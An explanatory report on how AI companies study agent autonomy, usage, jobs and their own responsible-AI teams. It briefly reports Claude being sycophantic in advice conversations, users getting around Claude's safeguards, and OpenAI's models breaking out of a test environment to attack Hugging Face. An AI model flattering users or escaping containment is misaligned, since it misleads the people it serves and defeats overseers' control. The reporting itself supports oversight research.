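Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much people let agents do alone. Part of the evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of these work periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

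New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

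That is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Those who found the agent unreliable may have given up earlier. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to show that experience itself changes people's behaviour.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The sample gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, as programming agents do, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action, such as a financial trade, was real or part of a test.

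The data are also of little use for studying multi-agent safety. Anthropic couldn't reliably link a customer's requests into one session, so it couldn't follow a sequence of actions and could easily have missed price-fixing between two companies' agents.

### Asking users directly

In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described in interviews how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared. People can raise subjects in an interview that they might not mention while asking for help with a spreadsheet. But even a sample this large can't show what the public thinks, because it includes only Claude users who accepted an invitation to take part and leaves out people who avoid AI.

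### How reliable are Claude's judgements?

A badly worded question can produce a false finding. In its guidance for outside researchers who used the tool in a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to identify each user's attitude to running. Claude might classify someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, because reading involves sitting still. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in every conversation, Claude will report a problem in each one. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

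The instructions for naming groups also encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, which can make ordinary behaviour sound bad. For example, Claude might label legal information "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude can therefore judge its own conversations too harshly as well as too kindly.

The tool's published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic warns against citing them for judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Some studies included their own checks of those judgements, but Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. Researchers can test their questions on public chats first, but questions that worked well there sometimes gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

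These users aren't typical of everyone who talks to a chatbot, either. About 40% of the conversations in the disempowerment study involved software development. Anthropic doesn't design Claude for companionship, so people might use an app that sells virtual partners far more for emotional reasons, and the harms could be very different. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same test on their own users.

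### What changed as a result

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is Anthropic's clearest example of research changing a model. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A University of Michigan article reports that about 6% of the conversations were requests for personal advice, most often about health or careers.

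Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these advice conversations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic used the research in training Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It then found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and that sycophancy also fell on other subjects.

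Earlier changes were mostly to Anthropic's safety systems. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes how the company used the Clio tool to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because their combined activity broke the rules, even though no single conversation did. Using the tool, Anthropic also found that safety filters had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and discussions of Dungeons & Dragons, while missing some requests to translate explicit material.

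The other studies led to smaller steps. Huang and colleagues found rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" in Claude's replies, which suggested that some users had got around its safeguards. They passed these cases to the safety teams. After the study of emotional use, Anthropic began working with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who are struggling. When Anthropic published the disempowerment study, it proposed safeguards that would look for patterns across a user's conversations, but it didn't announce any.

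These accounts of what changed all come from Anthropic. Outsiders would find it hard to check the story of the spam network, because only the company has the account records. The improvement in relationship advice is easier to test, since anyone with access to both models can send them the same questions and compare the answers. Testing whether less flattery leads to better decisions would require a trial that follows people after the conversation ends.

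## What have the companies' economists found about work?

Economists at Anthropic and OpenAI find that people use AI for some tasks in a large share of occupations, but see no clear effect on overall unemployment so far. The main warning sign is weaker hiring of young people in jobs where AI can do much of the work, which economists outside the companies have also found. Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 range from almost no effect on jobs to nearly one in five cognitive workers being unemployed.

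### What exposure measures

Most of this research starts from exposure, the share of a job's tasks that an AI system could speed up or do. The usual measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper co-written by OpenAI researchers. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. It counts as half if that would require extra software, such as a program that lets the model search a company's records.

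Suppose a job has 20 tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, a model with extra software could do the same for six more, and AI wouldn't help much with the other ten. The job's exposure is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.35.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, whereas earlier automation mostly affected routine manual and clerical work.

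An exposure of 0.35 doesn't mean 35% of workers will lose their jobs. If each of the 20 tasks takes two hours a week, halving the time for all ten exposed tasks frees ten hours out of 40. The employer could then do the same work with three people instead of four, or keep all four and take on more work. It could also decide not to buy the extra software.

The ratings are also guesses about what a model could do, whereas OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, tests models on work tasks. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote assignments based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, matching or beating the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026, and the company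 has released stronger models since.

GDPval leaves much office work untested. It gives the model a clear assignment and the files it needs, while an accountant may spend much of the day finding out what a client wants and chasing missing receipts.

### What people use AI for at work

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, measures how people use AI rather than how they could use it. Claude matches conversations to the tasks in O*NET, using the grouping tool described earlier. It also sorts them into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. "Translate this document" is automation. So is "edit this email" followed by "make it more casual", because the user only gives feedback. Talking through a plan with Claude is augmentation.

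In the first report, 57% of the conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation. Later in 2025, automation made up about half of use on Claude's website and app and about three-quarters of use through the API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. The first report also found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. That share had risen to 49% by Anthropic's January 2026 report.

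Anthropic's newest report, published in June 2026, has no single figure comparable to the original 43%. The earlier reports each sampled a single week. The new one samples conversations continuously and separates ordinary chats from work by agents, because the product makes a large difference. When people wrote a blog post in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had one human prompt. Automation can therefore rise because people switch products, even if they do the same work.

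The report also classifies what people get from their conversations. Explanations were the most common result in chat and Cowork (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%).

Matching conversations to tasks doesn't show who is doing the work. When Anthropic linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for tasks that O*NET lists under other occupations. So a rise in programming conversations could come from programmers handing over their work or from managers who have never programmed before.

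In the same survey, 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and respondents worried more about junior colleagues. People who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be benefiting from delegation, but people who already like AI may also delegate more. The respondents weren't typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women.

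*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found in OpenAI's data that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Writing was the most common use at work. Only about 4% of all messages involved programming, the largest category in Anthropic's first report. Neither company's users are a good sample of the workforce, so neither set of results is a reliable measure of AI use in the whole economy.

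### Which jobs might shrink?

OpenAI tried to get from exposure to jobs in *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which covers more than 900 US occupations. It has four inputs:

- exposure, based on the 2023 ratings;
- whether the job needs a person because of the law, personal trust or physical work;
- how much more of the service people would buy if it became cheaper;
- how much people already use ChatGPT for the job's tasks.

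Whether a job requires a person matters. Court reporters, for example, are among the workers most exposed to AI by some measures, but most US jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript.

AI's effect on employment depends partly on demand, because customers may buy more when prices fall. Suppose AI lets a design studio do the same work with 10% less labour, and the studio cuts its prices by 10%. If customers then buy 15% more, the studio needs 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 times as much labour as before, so employment rises by 3.5%. If they buy only 5% more, it needs 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 times as much, and employment falls by 5.5%.

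Richmond sorted jobs into four groups by exposure, the need for a person and demand, then compared the groups with ChatGPT use and official unemployment figures.

| Group | Share of jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time matched by ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
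| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The 18% is the share of jobs at relatively higher risk in the short term, and Richmond says it isn't a forecast of job losses. Jobs in the "will reorganise" group would still need people, but perhaps fewer.

Richmond treats the usage data as support for the framework because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for higher-risk jobs as for jobs with less immediate change. The figures support it only weakly. Use is almost as high in jobs that could grow (22.7%) as in higher-risk jobs (23.8%), so it doesn't distinguish the two groups. The threefold difference also mostly reflects how exposed the jobs are to AI, since people use ChatGPT for about 26% of what AI could affect in higher-risk jobs and 23% in jobs with less immediate change.

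OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 produced two of the other inputs: judgments of which jobs need a person and estimates of how demand would respond to lower prices. For teachers, its demand estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.72 in a Wisconsin study that Richmond cites. Richmond calls the estimates rough indicators, but they help determine whether an exposed job counts as growing or shrinking.

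Unemployment doesn't yet show the expected pattern, since it rose most in the group that should see the least change. Richmond concludes that it is still hard to link AI clearly to the overall labour market.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the whole US economy under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them. In the model, AI can take over some of the tasks of cognitive workers, the about 62% of workers who have management, professional, sales or office jobs. It affects other workers, such as electricians, only indirectly. Displaced cognitive workers need time to find other jobs.

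| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
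| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work affected, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. Without AI, unemployment in the model is 3.8% and workers' share of income is 60%.

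In the extreme scenario, the country becomes much richer but workers' total income doesn't rise. Workers get 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, the same as without AI. The entire gain goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, would make up for cognitive workers' losses.

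Some of the results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure well. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' wages could fall freely, their unemployment rate would be only 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If the economy had more trouble adding computers and other capital, the average wage would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. The model also leaves out recessions and advances in robotics.

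OpenAI's 18% is close to the 17.9% unemployment in Anthropic's extreme scenario only by coincidence. The 18% is the share of jobs under more pressure than others, with no estimate of how many will disappear, while the 17.9% is the unemployment rate that follows if AI advances very quickly. The two models also group jobs differently. Richmond separates data entry clerks from software developers, because cheaper software may create more demand for developers. Korinek and colleagues put both in one group with one wage, but unlike Richmond, they trace what happens to people who have to change occupation.

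Current data can't show which of the three scenarios is right, because they barely diverge before 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. When Korinek and colleagues put the answers of a sample of US adults into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario.

### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied its own employees, who use AI far more than most workers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined employment records, usage data, surveys and interviews. By August 2026, agents that employees personally directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

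Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of the technical workforce fell from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size over roughly the same period. If the technical staff had also tripled, from say 1,000 to 3,000, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 210 to 420. The study is therefore good evidence that Anthropic changed its hiring mix, but not that it got rid of its junior staff.

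AI seems to be part of the reason Anthropic has hired fewer beginners. In April 2026, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. But Anthropic is also famous and growing fast, so it can attract plenty of experienced applicants and might have hired fewer beginners anyway.

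The evidence on productivity has a similar weakness. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the number of code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose substantially after adoption. Colleagues were no more likely to delete or undo the agents' code than code written by people. But the engineers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who expected to benefit most may have adopted agents first. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily make software more useful.

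People became the bottleneck in work with AI agents. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*.

Anthropic presents itself as a possible "leading indicator" for other employers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, with a stock market listing expected soon. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its agents do six times as many hours of work as its staff. But a company that mainly wanted good publicity would probably not have drawn attention to its shrinking share of junior hires.

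Some of Anthropic's customers describe a similar change. For *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. These businesses chose to buy Claude, so they may have changed faster than others.

### What payrolls and official statistics show

The best-known independent evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. They found that employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since businesses began adopting generative AI widely (Fortune, 2025). The comparison accounted for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, so general trouble in the technology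 industry is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported a weaker version of the same pattern in a government survey of households. They introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which counts only tasks that people already use Claude for at work. Unemployment had not risen systematically in the most exposed occupations, but workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations than in 2022. As TechInformed notes, the result was barely statistically significant, and some of these people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

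Stanford's 13% and Anthropic's 14% measure different things. The first is about how many young people have these jobs, and the second is about how many move into them each month. Together they make a slowdown in hiring more plausible than either would alone.

A hiring slowdown would also explain why OpenAI found nothing alarming in the unemployment rates. Richmond's groups combine workers of all ages, so a problem for people in their early twenties could easily fail to show up in the average. Official figures also count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, which leaves out a graduate who can't find a first job and enrols in another degree.

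Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records. They ruled out that chatbots had changed earnings or working hours by more than 1% on average. Their data predate the wide use of agents, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in 2026 that the company's researchers don't yet see a significant effect from AI on the US labour market. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about large and lasting job losses. Both can be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future, but the company's own data don't yet show the losses Amodei expects.

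### Which results can outsiders check?

Company and independent researchers mostly agree about AI's current effects on work. Neither group has found a general rise in unemployment caused by AI, and both see signs of trouble for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, though they differ on how strong those signs are. The larger disagreements are about the future. Anthropic's own three scenarios differ from each other more than the company findings differ from the independent ones.

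The unemployment results are the easiest to check, because the household survey is public. An outsider repeating OpenAI's comparison would also need to know which group each occupation belongs to and how Richmond combined the inputs. OpenAI promised those details in a later technical appendix.

Outsiders can't check the shares of automation and augmentation in the same way. Anthropic publishes totals for others to analyse, but only Anthropic can test whether Claude sorted the underlying conversations correctly. OpenAI's usage figures come from consumer accounts, so they leave out much of the work people do through their employers' subscriptions. Neither company can normally tell whether a user who got help with a contract is a lawyer, a student or a tenant.

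Estimates of the time AI saves can be misleading when they are based on conversations. A conversation may show how quickly Claude drafted a contract but leave out the afternoon a lawyer spent checking it. An Anthropic study based on conversations with Claude implied that AI raised productivity on tasks about fivefold. Korinek and colleagues instead based their starting values on field trials and evidence from leading firms, and assumed gains of 35 to 57%.

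The independent research also uses the companies' data. The Stanford economists counted jobs using payroll records but ranked them by exposure to AI using ratings that OpenAI's researchers helped create. They also used Anthropic's Index to separate automation from augmentation, and found that young workers' employment fell mainly in jobs where AI automates tasks. Outsiders can check the fall in employment against other payroll data, but the link to automation could still be wrong if Claude put many of the Index's conversations in the wrong category.

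Official statistics also have problems. The share of businesses reporting that they use AI rose sharply when the US Census Bureau changed how it asks them about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). The increase between the figures from before and after the change came partly from the wording of the question.

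## Do companies keep the teams that do this work?

Companies often don't keep these teams, at least under the same name. In 2022 and 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch closed teams that studied the ethics or social effects of their technology, though some of the staff moved to similar jobs in the same company. Among the frontier companies, OpenAI has broken up several teams since 2024, and Anthropic has moved its societal and economic researchers into a larger institute. Google DeepMind's researchers have worked on the same subjects for years, with no known team closures.

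### The closures of 2022 and 2023

| Team | Date | Size | What happened to the staff | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | Most were to do similar work elsewhere at Meta, without a guarantee of a job | Other teams at Meta |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022 | Small, no exact public figure | Twitter laid off all but one | Nobody that Twitter named |
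| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Most had moved to other teams in 2022, and Microsoft laid off the rest | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| Twitch, responsible AI | March 2023 | No public figure | Twitch laid them off | Every team building AI products |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | No public figure | Most moved to the generative AI product group, others to AI infrastructure | The same groups |

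Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new features of Facebook and Instagram. When the Wall Street Journal reported the closure, Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals. Meta was already trying to save money, but the closure wasn't part of its first mass layoff, which came two months later.

Twitter's team studied the company's own algorithms. In 2021 it helped publish the finding that Twitter's ranking spread posts by right-leaning politicians more than posts by left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut about half of its staff a week later, and said the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

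That reason explains when the team closed, but not why it lost nearly everyone. If Musk had cut half the staff at random, a team of 15 would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing at least 14 people. Twitter evidently chose whole teams to cut, and Musk thought the company could do without this one.

Microsoft eliminated its team in two steps, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. In October 2022 it moved most of the members elsewhere in the company. An executive told them that Microsoft's leaders were under great pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. The remaining seven or so lost their jobs in March 2023, when Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people.

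The evidence about Twitch is the weakest. The Financial Times relied on a former employee, and Twitch, which Amazon owns, declined to comment. Twitch made the cuts during a layoff of about 400 people.

Meta's second team, Responsible AI, started in 2019 and had already shrunk in a reorganisation earlier in 2023. When Meta closed the team, it transferred staff to other groups while putting more people into generative AI. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

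### Does dispersal save the work?

These cases involve three kinds of event. Google dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021, but kept the team. Twitter and Twitch cut their teams during general layoffs. Meta moved its team's members to other groups in 2023. Microsoft moved most of its team to other groups and then laid off the rest.

Companies defend dispersal by arguing that it puts expertise where people make decisions. An ethicist on a product team hears about a feature while it is still a sketch and easy to change, whereas one on a central team may first see it a week before launch, when any objection means a delay. The Microsoft executive made this case in 2022, telling the Ethics and Society team that its work was moving into the product teams, not ending.

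The argument works well for harms caused by a single product. Before Microsoft closed the team, its members warned that the company's image generator could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Someone who worked on that product every day might have been better placed to get it changed.

The argument is weaker for research on groups of agents or on society. Nobody on a team that builds a shopping agent is responsible for finding out what happens to prices when a million such agents haggle with one another. No product team is responsible for studying the job market either, so research on employment can easily stop when the central team doing it closes.

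Dispersal also changes who judges a researcher's work. Someone who reports to the manager of a product may hesitate to recommend delaying it, particularly if the manager's bonus depends on the launch date. A central team gives researchers a boss with a different goal, though it doesn't remove this pressure.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI, but cut its Ethics and Society team, which had helped designers apply such rules to products. Microsoft reported that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company rose during 2023 from about 350 to more than 400, over half of them full-time.

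Microsoft continued its ethics work after closing one team. But its total responsible AI staff includes people who check that products follow the rules, which is different from studying how the products affect society. A company can employ more people in responsible AI every year while doing less research on questions its rules don't cover.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has a longer record of breaking up teams than Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two of the four teams below worked mainly on the dangers of powerful models, so the company has not targeted only social research teams.

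| Team | Broken up | Its job | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Make AI smarter than people safe | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Prepare OpenAI and society for AGI | Other teams, with economics going to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Promote OpenAI's stated mission | Other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Assess catastrophic risks from models | Leaders for each type of risk |

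Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced the end of the team when he resigned after more than six years at the company. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage wanted to work with fewer constraints and thought warnings about AI sounded less like hype when they came from outside the industry. OpenAI offered him funding, computing power and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might make him less independent or make him appear so.

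The team's job had already narrowed. Brundage had once worked on AI testing methods and current governance questions, but by the end he dealt only with the possible arrival of AGI. Other executives had taken over much of the nearer-term policy work. Meyer suggests that losing the economists to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, though he didn't say so.

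The team's economists moved together to a boss with an economics title, and OpenAI went on to publish large studies of how people use ChatGPT and which jobs AI might change. Brundage didn't say where the other staff went, and OpenAI seems to have produced no later body of work that continues theirs. This suggests that research is more likely to survive when a group moves together than when its members scatter.

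Even so, some researchers in the economics group later resigned. Zoë Hitzig, who studied AI's economic effects at OpenAI, now works at Anthropic.

The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence about whether companies keep research teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

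Accounts of what the team did differ. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cites OpenAI's description of work on keeping its systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. The website Ftrain quotes another version of the same TechCrunch article, in which the team's job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. The second description is closer to Platformer's. If it is right, the team OpenAI disbanded reminded people of the company's purpose and did not measure how its products affected them.

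The most recent case shows why "disbanded" can be misleading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that it had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

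The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ on whether it still amounts to a team. One executive over all three areas should help with risks that cross them, though Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture.

That objection matters for multi-agent safety. A few weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is a failure to secure systems and contain agents, and perhaps also to foresee how the agents would work together. None of the three areas OpenAI named is about interactions between agents or AI's effects on work and public life.

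### Anthropic's small team and larger institute

Anthropic has kept its Societal Impacts team, but the team was tiny for most of its history. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a December 2025 profile in The Verge, put it at nine people out of more than 2,000 employees. Deep Ganguli, who built the team over four years, described its job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise.

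The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's other large competitors had no direct equivalent. Google DeepMind's sociotechnical researchers do some similar work, so the claim is most accurate if it refers to a separate team that studies society broadly. The work could still easily disappear, since Anthropic would have lost most of the only team of its kind if five of the nine members had left for one rival.

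On 11 March 2026, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). The institute combined the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams with the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, including in cyberattacks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, left his job as head of public policy to lead it. Anthropic also announced new work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will affect the legal system.

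The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. That figure covers all three teams and the new hires, so Societal Impacts may not have grown beyond its earlier nine people.

Clark told The Verge that he expected the Institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future (Field, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*). Starting from 30 people, it would have 60 in March 2027 and 120 a year later. But Anthropic itself had roughly tripled in size between early 2025 and 2026. If the company kept growing at that pace, the Institute would make up a smaller share of it every year, even while doubling.

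The Institute's computing power is less secure than its staff. Apart from what it needs to train new models, Anthropic allocates computing power week by week according to what seems most important, and it has not reserved a share for the Institute. Clark didn't expect conflicts over this. A week with little computing power may not matter much for interviews or economic modelling. Experiments with many agents need much more, so a product launch could delay them for weeks even if nobody decided to end them.

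Clark's reason for expecting support was commercial. "People tend to buy trust," he told Field, and he called Anthropic's spending on safety a source of profit, not a cost. This is a better guarantee than goodwill alone, because even executives who care only about revenue have a reason to keep the teams. But it protects some findings more than others. A study that leads Anthropic to make Claude less flattering can help sell Claude, while a study showing that businesses stop hiring graduates after buying Claude may put off customers.

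Some of the Institute's researchers came from rival companies. Matt Botvinick, who leads its work on AI and the law, was a senior director of research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the papers on the Habermas Machine. Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and left after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. At Anthropic, her job is to connect economic research to model training. Researchers who make such moves still apply their expertise in the field, but they leave behind the usage data they worked with at their old company.

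People leave Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study of how Claude can disempower its users, resigned weeks before the Institute opened and warned that "the world is in peril", as Ekpotu notes. The study was already public by then, but whether anyone repeats it each year depends on who stays.

### What the Institute has done since March

The Institute published a research agenda in May 2026. According to Anthropic, the Institute wrote it with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit, and expects its findings to become important evidence for the trust. That gives the researchers an audience with more authority than the product managers. The agenda also includes questions about what norms develop among AI agents and how agents influence one another's preferences. These questions fall within the subjects Societal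 Impacts studies, so the future of multi-agent research at Anthropic depends partly on that team.

Much of the visible growth has been in economics. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on how society could prepare for AI's economic effects, including how companies introduce AI and how workers change jobs. This is at least 20 times what Google DeepMind and its partners offered for multi-agent research a month earlier. It is also far more than 30 researchers are likely to cost, which suggests Anthropic finds it easier to fund outside economics research than to hire people to do it.

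The economists have some access to decisions inside the company. In September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers and away from replacing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that he said he didn't know if this was possible. He presented the work as part of an effort to weigh the public harms of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. Anthropic has not yet announced any product changes as a result.

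Publications have continued. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 30 posts from Societal Impacts and 28 from Economics, together 25% of its 232 posts, up from 23% on 11 November. Some of the increase may come from relabelling, since the Alignment team's total fell by one over the same period.

There seems to be no public staff count for the Institute since its launch, so outsiders can't tell whether it is on course to double. Anthropic has changed a great deal around it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public company worth $1 trillion that is losing some of the allies who helped create it. Public investors may accept Clark's view that trust is profitable, but they can also ask for evidence each quarter.

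### Google DeepMind's quieter continuity

Google DeepMind's groups are harder to follow because the company doesn't list research by team as Anthropic does, and there seem to be no public staff numbers for its ethics or multi-agent researchers. Its publications are the best available evidence, and they show some researchers continuing this work for an unusually long time. Joel Leibo led the apple-gathering experiments in 2017 and co-wrote a paper on agent economies in 2025. Laura Weidinger led the list of language-model harms in 2021 and was a senior author of the manipulation study in 2026.

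In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind so that they would be closer to the people building the models. Closeness to developers is also the usual argument for splitting such teams up among products, but Pichai moved whole teams to another research organisation.

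Long careers don't prove that a group is secure, because a few senior researchers can keep publishing while the team around them shrinks, and papers often appear a year or more after the work. Botvinick's departure also shows that the company can lose people who started a line of research. One good sign for the multi-agent group is that Google DeepMind publicly backed the call for outside research in June 2026 and contributed some money to it.

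### What the surviving teams have in common

Most of the surviving teams have a powerful sponsor whose own job depends on their work. For Anthropic's Institute, that person is a company co-founder. For OpenAI's economists it is the chief economist, and for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI it is the chief responsible AI officer. A sponsor can argue for a team when budgets are short but can't guarantee that it will survive. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally announced its leader.

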